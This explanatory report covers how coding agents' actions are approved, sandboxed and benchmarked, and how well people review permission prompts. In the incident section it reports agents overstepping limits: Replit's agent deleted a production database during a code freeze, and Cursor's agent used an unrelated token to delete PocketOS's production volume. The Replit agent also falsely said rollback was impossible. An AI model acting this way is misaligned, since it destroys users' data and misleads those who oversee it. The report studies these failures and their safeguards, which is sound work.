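# How human confirmation and automatic approval of coding agents' actions affect benchmark validity and safety

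## How a coding agent's actions get approved

A coding agent is a large language model with tools for working on software. It can read and change a project's files, run commands in a terminal and reach the network. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Amazon's Kiro. Because a command can do damage, such as deleting a database, each product has a way to approve an action before it happens. Either the user or a second model acting for the user reviews the request, unless the user has accepted every action in advance.

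Companies and researchers test the same agents on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Benchmark runs usually have no approver, so a published score can describe an agent working under different rules from those that apply when people use it.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness to act. The harness is the software around the model that carries out its tool calls, shows it the results and enforces permissions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model proposes an action and the harness executes it and returns the output, until the model finishes its turn.

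Suppose a user asks for a fix to one failing test in a JavaScript project. The first pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The model proposes an action, here `npm test`, the command that runs the project's tests.
2. The harness checks the proposal against its permission rules. A rule may allow the command, forbid it or require approval, and in the last case the agent waits for an answer.
3. If the command gets through, the harness runs it.
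4. The output returns to the model, which now has the error message to work from.

The model next proposes an edit to the source file and then a second `npm test`. Each goes through the same steps. When the tests pass, the model writes a closing message and the loop ends.

Reading files usually doesn't need approval. According to GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*, Copilot's command-line tool searches and reads automatically, but prompts for actions that can modify the system. A single task can still require several approvals. In Giri and Raina's (2026) example of a failing test, from *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, Kiro would pause before running the tests, before editing the source file, and again before rerunning the tests. Over one week of interactive sessions, Kiro's command-line tool asked for permission before 15.8% of tool calls.

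The user's answer can also affect what happens later in the session. In GitHub Copilot's command-line interface, the user can approve the one command, approve the tool it uses for the rest of the session, or refuse and tell Copilot what to do instead. In GitHub's example, a user who approves `rm` for the session when asked about `rm ./this-file.txt`, which deletes a single file, has also approved `rm -rf ./*`, which deletes everything in the folder.

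### Permission prompts and agents' questions

All the pauses so far were permission prompts, which the harness raises because a rule covers the action, regardless of the model's assessment. The prompt for `npm test` would appear even if the model classified the command as harmless with complete confidence.

An agent's question comes from the model, which decides partway through the work to ask, for instance, which of two date formats the repaired function should return, or whether it may delete an old branch. The second question is a request for permission and may look to the user much like an approval prompt. But no rule required it, and a less careful model would have deleted the branch without asking.

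Products turn off approval requests and clarifying questions separately. GitHub explains that with the `--allow-all` option in Copilot's command-line tool, Copilot no longer requests approval for tools, file paths or web addresses, but still stops at decision points to ask what the user wants. Another option, `--no-ask-user`, suppresses those questions and leaves the agent to decide alone. In Claude Code, the model asks the user questions through a built-in tool called `AskUserQuestion`. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists it among the actions that no mode, not even bypass mode, approves automatically.

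A user who has turned off permission prompts may come back to find the agent waiting for an answer. If there is no user, the outcome depends on how the run was launched. According to the September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code denies the few calls that would still prompt in scripted runs in bypass mode. Its `dontAsk` mode, meant for automated pipelines, denies `AskUserQuestion` even when an allow rule matches it. The model may well have identified a missing fact, but it has to continue without it.

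The two kinds of asking are not fully independent, though. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions, and Anthropic notes that the mode also nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. Switching from manual approval to auto mode therefore changes both who approves actions and how readily the model asks clarifying questions.

### Approval settings at the end of 2026

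All four products now offer roughly the same range of approval settings. In manual approval, the user answers each prompt. Standing allow rules exempt chosen actions from these prompts in advance. In automated review, a model or program approves or blocks actions in place of a person. Bypass mode lets actions run without review.

Automated review is the newest of these in most of the products. OpenAI released its version in April 2026 (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026). GitHub made assisted permissions generally available in October (GitHub, 2026), and Kiro's "Approve for me" followed in November. In Codex, OpenAI calls the manual setting "Ask for approval".

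| | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Manual mode: prompts for most edits, shell commands and network access | Ask for approval: prompts for internet access and for anything beyond the workspace | Manual: prompts for edits, web addresses and commands that can modify the system | Prompts before many actions |
| Standing allow rules | Allow rules; `acceptEdits` mode for file edits | Rules for command prefixes; extra writable folders | `--allow-tool` options; saved approvals | Allow rules |
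| Automated review | Auto mode | Auto-review | Assisted permissions | Approve for me |
| Bypass | `bypassPermissions` | Full access | Allow all (`--allow-all` or `--yolo`) | `trust-all-tools` |
| Current default | Auto mode, in interactive terminal and VS Code sessions | Ask for approval | Manual, unless an administrator chooses another mode | Manual; Approve for me is off |
| Source | Anthropic | OpenAI | GitHub | Giri and Raina |

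Anthropic is the only one of the four companies that has made automated review the default. The change took effect on August 14 for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Version 2.1.283 later extended it to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions generally. In September, Anthropic still listed Manual as the starting mode for `claude -p`, the command that runs Claude Code without an interactive session. At that time, a benchmark script that used this command without setting a mode therefore started in Manual rather than auto mode, the default for many interactive users.

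The other products require users to opt in. Users of OpenAI's desktop app must enable Auto-review and Full access in the settings before either appears in the permissions menu. Copilot users select assisted permissions themselves, although GitHub lets enterprise administrators choose the starting mode and block Allow All. If policy blocks the chosen default, the session starts with manual approval.

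The labels in the table hide a lot of variation. In the failing-test example, Claude Code in Manual mode would normally prompt three times, once for the edit and once for each of the two test runs. In `acceptEdits` mode it would prompt only for the test runs, and with an allow rule for `npm test` it would prompt only for the edit. Codex on its default setting would probably not prompt at all, because it is allowed to edit files and run routine local commands in the workspace without asking. Researchers could describe any of these setups as "manual approval" when reporting an experiment.

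In Claude Code's bypass mode, deny rules still block actions, and the user still gets a prompt for any tool covered by an explicit "ask" rule. By default, the harness also stops commands that it recognises as deleting a critical path, such as the user's whole home folder. Copilot's deny rules likewise take precedence over `--allow-all`. What an agent could do in a given run therefore depends on the rules in force as well as the mode.

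### What a sandbox does

Approval determines whether an action runs but doesn't limit what the action does once it starts. Someone who approves `npm test` also approves whatever the project's test scripts contain. GitHub warns that an ordinary shell command has all the permissions of the user's account, so it can install packages, push code or delete files.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the damage an action can do by restricting which files, networks and credentials the action can reach. In Claude Code, the operating system enforces these restrictions on shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. If a test script tries to send a file to an unknown server and the sandbox blocks that server, the transfer fails, even if the user approved the command. But a sandbox doesn't assess whether a permitted action is sensible, so an agent with write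 access to the project folder can still delete the wrong file there.

OpenAI describes sandboxing and approvals as "different controls that work together". Codex works inside the sandbox without asking and requests approval when it needs to cross the boundary, so the width of the sandbox largely determines how often approval is needed. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. Sending those 720 to an automated reviewer, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", does not by itself give the agent new access.

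Claude Code keeps its permission checks and its sandbox more separate. Sandboxed commands still go through the usual permission checks unless the user chooses a setting that allows them automatically. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so Claude's file-editing tools run outside it. GitHub (2026) announced in October that Copilot's local sandbox can restrict files, network access and credentials. In the Copilot app, this sandbox is off by default (GitHub, 2026). Kiro's desktop and command-line versions also have an optional sandbox.

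Readers can learn little from the phrase "without approval" about how much harm an agent could have done. In Codex, the approval policy `never` stops all approval prompts, but OpenAI uses the term "full access" only for that policy combined with a sandbox setting that removes the file and network limits. An agent may run without prompts in a tight sandbox, or with no sandbox while its user approves every command.

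### Benchmarks and what their scores mean

A benchmark gives different agents the same tasks and scores them in the same way. In a typical coding benchmark, each task is a copy of a software project with a known fault, plus a written description of what needs fixing. The agent works on the copy until it stops or runs out of time. A program then runs tests that the agent never saw, some to check that the fault is gone and others to check that the rest of the project still works. The task counts as solved if all the tests pass, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved. Hiding the tests makes it harder for an agent to write code that does nothing but pass them.

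Tests of this kind examine the code the agent leaves behind, and generally don't show whether it asked before an irreversible step or deleted something unrelated along the way. Ji and colleagues built a benchmark, UnderspecBench, to catch such cases. Its tasks are routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting stale branches of a code repository, and the instructions are often vague about the target or the scope. A program compares the environment before and after the run to check whether the agent changed anything it should have left alone. As Ji and colleagues point out, an agent that force-deletes a protected branch has, in a sense, "done the task", and a score based on completion alone could count that as a success.

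This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a score measures what its publishers say it measures. The percentage of hidden tests passed may be a good measure of the ability to fix bugs. But if a company offers the same number as evidence that developers can safely leave the agent unattended, it is claiming something the tests did not measure.

Two scores are comparable if the runs behind them were alike in everything that matters except the thing being compared, usually the model. Suppose one model solves 70% of tasks in bypass mode, and another solves 65% in a harness that denies some of its commands. The five-point difference might come from the models or from the permissions, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

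A test is realistic to the extent that its conditions resemble those of actual use. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, and Giri and Raina found `trust-all-tools` on from the start in 13.4% of sessions in Kiro's command-line tool. A benchmark run in bypass mode is therefore fairly realistic for those sessions but less so for the rest. If every laboratory tested in bypass mode with the same rules and the same sandbox, the scores would be easy to compare but would still describe a minority of actual use.

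There are good practical reasons to leave human approval out of a benchmark. Ji and colleagues ran the 2,208 versions of the instructions in UnderspecBench on five combinations of agent and model, about 11,000 runs in total. A person could not answer every confirmation prompt consistently across that many runs. The researchers switched off confirmation of individual actions and ran each agent in an isolated container with restricted network access, the kind of environment for which Anthropic recommends bypass mode.

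The products, however, rely on a user who is present and knows what the task is for. By default, Codex pauses before using the internet. Kiro's automated reviewer defers to the user when it cannot decide, and Claude may ask a question even in bypass mode. Benchmarks usually have no such user, so an action that a user might have stopped goes ahead, and a question gets a stock reply or none.

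## When a coding agent should stop and ask

Answering a question takes a user a few seconds, while repairing a bad action can take hours or be impossible. But an agent that asked before every step would waste the time it was supposed to save. Developers therefore want it to ask only when there is a real chance that it has misunderstood the task or that the user would object.

Sometimes an agent should ask because the instruction doesn't make clear what it may do. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "Review my calendar for conflicts tomorrow and tell me what you find." Moving a meeting might resolve a conflict, but the user asked only for a report, so it is unclear whether the agent may make the change. An instruction can also omit a fact the agent needs. An agent told to move "the final report" to an archive folder can't tell which file to move if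 two are called `final_report.pdf` and someone edited both that day.

The consequences of an action can also be a reason to ask. An instruction such as "clean up my Downloads folder" could cover either moving files to the Trash or permanently deleting them, but permanent deletion calls for more caution because the user can't restore the files. Actions that affect other people also need more care, because a mistake may harm someone other than the person who gave the instruction. For example, restarting a shared server interrupts colleagues who know nothing about the task.

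### Permission and information

A coding agent may need to ask for permission or for information. It may need permission to permanently delete a file even when it knows every relevant fact, and it may need to ask which of two reports the user means even when the user has clearly authorized moving one. Benchmarks that send the same "yes" whatever the agent asks handle only requests for permission properly, because a "yes" doesn't tell the agent which report to move.

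A user who wants fewer interruptions can grant permission in advance with an allow rule, but can supply a missing fact only by giving a more precise instruction. In bypass mode, the agent can move either report without approval and still can't tell which one the user meant.

Pochampally classified 227 questions that models asked while working on tasks with tools. Only 120 were simple requests for permission. The others offered the user a choice, asked about timing, or combined a request for permission with a request for information.

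### Weighing a question against a mistake

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a way for software to decide whether to act, ask or wait. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and helped schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something from the text of a message. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or fill in the appointment.

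Horvitz compares these options by expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If *q* is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utility of acting without asking is

*q* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *q*) × *u*(act, unwanted)

where *u* is the value of an outcome to the user. The formulas for asking and for waiting have the same form, and the program picks the option with the highest result. An unwanted question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but asking first is worse than simply doing what the user wants. This produces two thresholds: the program waits when *q* is low, asks in the middle range and acts when *q* is high. LookOut's users could set both thresholds themselves.

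A coding agent in the middle of a task mostly has to choose between asking and acting. A simpler rule covers that choice. It follows the spirit of Horvitz's paper but doesn't appear there. Let *p* be the chance that the action is bad, *L* the loss if a bad action runs, *c* the cost of interrupting the user, and *d* the approver's catch rate, meaning the share of bad actions that the approver blocks. The costs are then as follows:

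| | Action is harmless | Action is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0 | *L* |
| Ask first | *c* | *c*, plus *L* if the approver misses it |

Acting without asking costs *p* × *L* on average. Asking costs *c* every time, plus *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* for the bad actions that the approver lets through. Asking is cheaper when

*c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* < *p* × *L*

which simplifies to

***p* × *d* × *L* > *c***

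Suppose an agent wants to run a cleanup command that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting something important (*p* = 0.001). Repairing the damage would take eight hours (*L* = 480 minutes), answering the question takes 15 seconds (*c* = 0.25 minutes), and the user catches every bad command (*d* = 1). The left side is 0.001 × 1 × 480 = 0.48 minutes. That is more than 0.25, so the agent should ask, even though 999 of every 1,000 such commands are harmless. The break-even value of *p* is 0.25 ÷ 480, or about 0.00052 (roughly 1 in 1,900).

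If the user catches only half of the bad commands, the left side falls to 0.24 minutes, and asking the user is no longer quite worthwhile. Real reviewers miss some bad commands, so *d* = 1 is the best case for asking.

*L* is smaller when an action is easy to undo. If the command only moves files to the Trash and restoring them takes two minutes, the break-even *p* rises to 12.5%, and an agent that is fairly sure it is right should go ahead. The rule also applies when the agent lacks a fact. If two reports are equally likely to be the right one, a guess has a 50% chance of being wrong. If a wrong guess wastes five minutes and the user's answer settles the matter, asking takes 0.25 minutes and saves 2.5 minutes on average.

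The rule doesn't account for harmless actions that the approver wrongly blocks. It also treats *c* and *d* as fixed, although a user who has already answered thirty prompts may find the next one more annoying and read it less carefully. Finally, it omits the option of taking a safer action. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when the user's goal is uncertain, and an agent that moves a file to the Trash instead of permanently deleting it may not need to ask.

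The risk *p* is the hardest quantity to estimate. In the cleanup example, the agent should ask if the risk is 1 in 1,000 but not if it is 1 in 3,000, and I doubt that any model or person can tell those apart by looking at a single command. Permission prompts avoid this problem by covering whole categories of action. An agent's decision to ask depends on the model's estimate of *p*, which will be too low when the model has confidently misread the situation.

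### What models do when they judge and when they act

Pochampally built DelegationBench to test whether models respond to the reasons for asking. It has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model decides whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Only 24 of the scenarios concern code or computer systems. The rest are about files, calendars, messages, purchases and publishing, so the results apply somewhat indirectly to coding agents.

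The core of the benchmark is 48 matched pairs of scenarios. The scenarios in each pair are meant to differ in only one of four features, with twelve pairs for each: whether the user requested the action, how serious a mistake would be, whether the action can be undone, or whether other people will see the result. In one pair, the calendar change is the same, but the user asks the agent to move the meeting in the first scenario and to review the calendar and report back in the second. A model that accounts for scope should act less often in the second scenario.

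Ten models judged every scenario five times. They responded most strongly to scope. When the instruction no longer covered the action, each model chose to act at least 78 percentage points less often. Making the action irreversible lowered the rate by 17 to 63 points, depending on the model, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points. These two ranges are rough because 13 of the 24 pairs involved also changed something else. Visibility to other people made little difference. In twelve scenarios that plainly left out a fact, all ten models asked for it every time.

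The right answers are less clear. Three computer-science students labelled the 156 scenarios, and all three agreed on only 79. For 8 of the 12 actions that went beyond the user's request, at least two of the students would have gone ahead anyway, so the models were stricter than the students about such actions.

High agreement with the students' labels can also be misleading. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looks for phrases suggesting missing information and words suggesting risk. It matched the majority label in 69.1% of scenarios, better than eight of the ten models, but its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs, so it would be a poor way to decide when to ask.

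Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks in a simulated environment with 15 tools. The model no longer saw a proposed action and had to construct its own tool calls. It could put a question to the user at any turn. All ten models asked less often than they had when judging the same scenarios:

| Model | Asked when judging (%) | Asked when acting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5 | 4.2 |
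| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6 | 14.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 23.4 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3 | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.8 | 4.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.0 | 0.4 |

*Source: Pochampally.*

The ranking of the models also changes. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked the most when judging but the second least when acting, so a company that picked it for its caution on the judging test would have been badly misled.

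The experiment doesn't show why the rates fell, because the second test not only hid the proposed action but also used a different response format and never mentioned permission. A shift to safer actions that needed no question probably accounts for little of the drop. Two reviewers examined a sample of the tool calls, and their results imply that about 94% to 96% of the calls to the proposed tool did essentially what the proposed action would have done.

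Models are much better at deciding whether to act or ask when they have a written rule. Pochampally gave three models explicit policies, such as one that allows rescheduling a meeting if every attendee is an employee, unless the time slot is protected. Their accuracy, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, was between 97.3% and 100%. All six errors were unnecessary questions. In a separate test with standing policies, models from five families acted without a required approval in only 2 of 600 cases.

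This is encouraging for users who are willing to state which actions need approval. But in each of these tests, the model received a short policy and all the relevant facts, then made one decision. In a long coding session, the model also has to recognize, many steps after reading the policy, that it applies to its next action.

### Vague instructions and destructive commands

Ji and colleagues tested coding agents more directly with UnderspecBench, a benchmark of routine maintenance jobs. It has 69 families of tasks, each based on a documented incident, a known software vulnerability or the behaviour of a particular tool. For each family, the researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction and produced 32 versions of it by combining four levels of clarity about the intended action, four levels of precision about the target and two types of system. The target descriptions ranged from a unique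 name to something like "the old one". The system was either contained or a shared or production system, where a mistake would spread and could not be undone. The project files, the tools and the correct action stayed the same across all 32 versions, so the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to the wording.

In the rule above, a vaguer target raises *p* and a production system raises *L*, so either should make an agent more reluctant to act without asking. Making the target vaguer had a weak effect, lowering the share of runs in which the agents acted from 70.9% to 59.5%. Moving from a contained system to a production one had almost no effect, lowering the share from 65.5% to 64.0%.

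That drop was far smaller than the increase in risk. Among the runs in which the agents acted, the share that hit a wrong target rose from 9.6% when the target was uniquely named to 75.1% when the description was vaguest. If *p* is 0.75 and a question takes 15 seconds, asking a reliable approver is worthwhile whenever a mistake would waste more than 20 seconds.

Across the whole benchmark, agents changed the wrong target or exceeded the necessary scope in 27.0% to 46.3% of runs, depending on the agent and model. The higher range in the abstract, 55.8% to 67.8% "of runs", includes only runs in which the agent acted.

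How often the agents asked varied widely. OpenCode, an open coding agent, asked in 1.7% of runs with the model DeepSeek-v4, while Claude Code asked in 44.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Outright refusals never exceeded 2.5%. Agents asked more when the target was vaguer, but whether the system was in production made little difference. Ji and colleagues think this is because a missing target suggests an obvious question, such as which of three branches to delete, whereas a dangerous operation with a clear target leaves no fact to ask about. If they are right, these agents ask mainly to get information and rarely to get permission for an action that seems dangerous.

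How often a model asks also depends on the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex and in 10.5% inside OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. The researchers suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit option, though they did not test this. The gap was smaller for Claude Haiku 4.5, which asked in 44.5% of runs in Claude Code and 38.3% in OpenCode.

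Ji and colleagues used fairly small models and ran them with no user available to answer, so the rates may not carry over to larger models or to sessions with a user present. They also compared only two kinds of system, contained and production, and distinguished them only by wording. Even so, the distinction made little difference to the agents' behavior in any of the five combinations.

### Two database deletions

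In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). SFist (2025) quotes the instruction as "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

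These were instructions to the model, and Lemkin complained afterwards that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in such apps. Nothing in the reports suggests that the agent needed permission to change the database. Preventing the deletion therefore depended on the model following an explicit rule, which the models in DelegationBench did almost perfectly a year later. The Replit agent was older and worked on a real project over many days, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the incident is a good reason not to rely on written rules alone.

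Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had told him a rollback was impossible. Replit's chief executive then announced that the company was separating development and production databases and working on a mode in which the agent could only plan.

The second deletion happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, was running Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a delete request to Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume held the production database. The deletion took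 nine seconds, and the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

The accounts are less clear about confirmation than the headlines suggest. Farrant (2026) writes in *AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology* that the agent acted "without any human approval". Crane's complaint of "No confirmation step" is about Railway's API, which carried out the request at once. He doesn't mention which approval setting Cursor was using. According to a reply in *Critical incident*, a thread on Cursor's forum, the agent runs commands without confirmation if the user has enabled Auto-Run or put the command on an allowlist. A reply in another thread, *Agent did remove file without confirmation*, says that Cursor's default mode relies on sandbox restrictions instead of asking for approval of each command. Either could explain why there was no prompt, but neither thread is about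 PocketOS.

The agent didn't ask. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that it "should have asked you first". A model's later account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, as the Replit agent's false statement about the rollback shows. But if this account is accurate, the agent's estimate of *p* was far too low, and a rule based on that estimate would not have made it ask. The agent also quoted a standing rule against destructive commands, but the rule mentioned only Git, the version-control tool, so the agent would have had to infer that it also applied to deleting a storage volume.

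A confirmation prompt might not have saved the database either. The request contained the word `volumeDelete` and a long identifier, but nothing in it showed that the volume belonged to production. Crane would have had to look up the identifier to see the danger.

Railway responded by making mistaken deletions easier to undo. According to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, users who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested directly by a program took effect immediately. Railway recovered the PocketOS database and extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions. If a user notices the error in time and can reverse it in five minutes, *L* falls from a working day to five minutes, and the break-even *p* in the earlier example rises from about 0.05% to 5%.

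## How well people review permission requests

A permission prompt prevents harm only if the person answering it refuses the bad actions, so the ask-or-act rule depends heavily on the catch rate, *d*. In several experiments in 2026, people's average catch rates ranged from about 14% to 76%, depending on the interface, the kind of request and whether the reviewers were expecting trouble.

### What approval rates show

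Users approve almost all permission requests. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), they accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts as of March. In August, Anthropic reported 97%. Giri and Raina report 97.1% for Kiro's command-line tool. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of tool calls, so its users refused about 5 of every 1,000 actions the agent attempted.

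Users could read every request carefully and still produce these figures, because most requests are harmless. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, and someone who never read them would approve 100%. Ordinary refusals, such as those from users who would rather do the step another way, would easily hide that difference of 0.1 percentage points. The approval rate therefore carries almost no information about *d*. The rise from 93% to 97% is also weak evidence that users became less careful, because the models and the mix of users changed over the same months.

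The contrast with plans is more informative. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Many of those rejections are probably about design rather than danger, so this rate doesn't measure how often users catch danger either. But users could hardly reject that many plans without reading a good share of them.

Users' settings suggest that they find permission prompts tiresome. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and most of these rules were very broad. Some allowed any command, and many more allowed any Python or Node script, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent to allowing any command. In all, 62% of users had either tried bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Anthropic calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, meaning that after approving enough requests,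 people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

To measure how often people catch dangerous requests, researchers need to know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

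The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the comparison follows from the totals:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

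*Source: Anthropic; the 137, 110, 116 and 910 are calculated from its figures.*

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, about 5%. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The share of dangerous commands that people blocked also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

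With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. The setting is a bigger concern, because the testers had no files or customers of their own to lose, and approving a destructive command in a throwaway environment is a less serious lapse than approving it at work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It doesn't report how often safe actions were blocked in the experiment, even though an approver who refused everything would have scored 100%.

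On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and these commands were meant to be easy to recognize. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for was more common under manual approval than in auto mode (6.3% against 2.4%). However, users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work.

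The 13.6% is best treated as an estimate for someone reviewing routine prompts with little at stake. A database administrator about to change a live system would probably do better, but none of these experiments tested that situation.

### What a low catch rate does to the ask-or-act rule

In the cleanup example, asking a perfect approver saved 0.48 minutes per command and took 0.25. With a catch rate of *d* = 0.136, asking saves only 0.065 minutes, so under the rule the agent should act without asking. The break-even risk rises from about 1 in 1,900 to about 1 in 260, and to about 1 in 96 at the 5% catch rate found late in sessions.

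The totals for 1,000 such commands, one of which is dangerous on average, are as follows:

| Approver | Time spent answering (min) | Expected loss (min) | Total (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 480 | 480 |
| Catches everything, 15 seconds each | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Catches 13.6%, 15 seconds each | 250 | 415 | 665 |
| Catches 13.6%, 2 seconds each | 33 | 415 | 448 |

The last row assumes two seconds per prompt instead of 15, because someone who approves by reflex answers quickly. At that speed, asking is slightly better than not asking, but only because it takes so little time. The user still bears 86% of the expected loss, and may well believe that the prompts protect them.

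The rule only compares asking with acting, so "act without asking" doesn't mean the command is safe. If *d* is this low and *L* is large, it is better to raise *d* by improving the review or lower *L* by making the action reversible.

### Reviewers who expect trouble

People do much better when they are looking for threats. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Across more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed a third of the threats but only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes the whole disk.

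That is a catch rate of about 88% for obviously destructive commands, compared with 13.6% for the clearly dangerous ones in Anthropic's study. The commands and the people differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Anthropic's testers mostly didn't look at the commands, rather than looking and not understanding them. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and the players knew it was a test. Some of their success also came from excessive caution, since 35.2% of players caught every threat but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

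How well people review a request also depends on what the prompt shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient is approved and the prompt doesn't show where the data came from.

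The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, from email, document and purchasing tasks.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
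| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

*Source: Hossain and colleagues.*

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The further gain from organizing them is uncertain because the adjusted difference between the last two versions was 7.9 points, with an interval that included zero. In earlier experiments reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people using an interface that spelled out an agent's assumptions found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

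The fuller prompts also take about twice as long to answer. If a dangerous action would cause an eight-hour loss, the figures from Hossain and colleagues imply that the last version is worth its extra 17 seconds over the short description only when the chance of danger exceeds roughly 1 in 500. Showing it before every test run would waste a lot of users' time.

Command prompts are often hard to judge, however long someone looks at them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. It describes how compiling a project with `cargo build` can run a malicious dependency that reads the user's private login key. The prompt would show only an ordinary build command, which reveals even less than the PocketOS deletion request.

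### What developers say they do

In two surveys from the autumn of 2026, developers reported their reviewing habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, recruited through social media and a paid research platform. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among the other developers the share was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

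How carefully developers review code is therefore a poor predictor of how they handle permission prompts. One reason may be that a diff shows which lines of code changed, while a command has not yet run when the prompt appears, and its effects may never show up in the code. However, developers who inspected diffs reported reviewing four of the seven action types more closely, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

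Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Warning developers about such problems in a training course may therefore do little to improve *d*.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they were concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests again and again.

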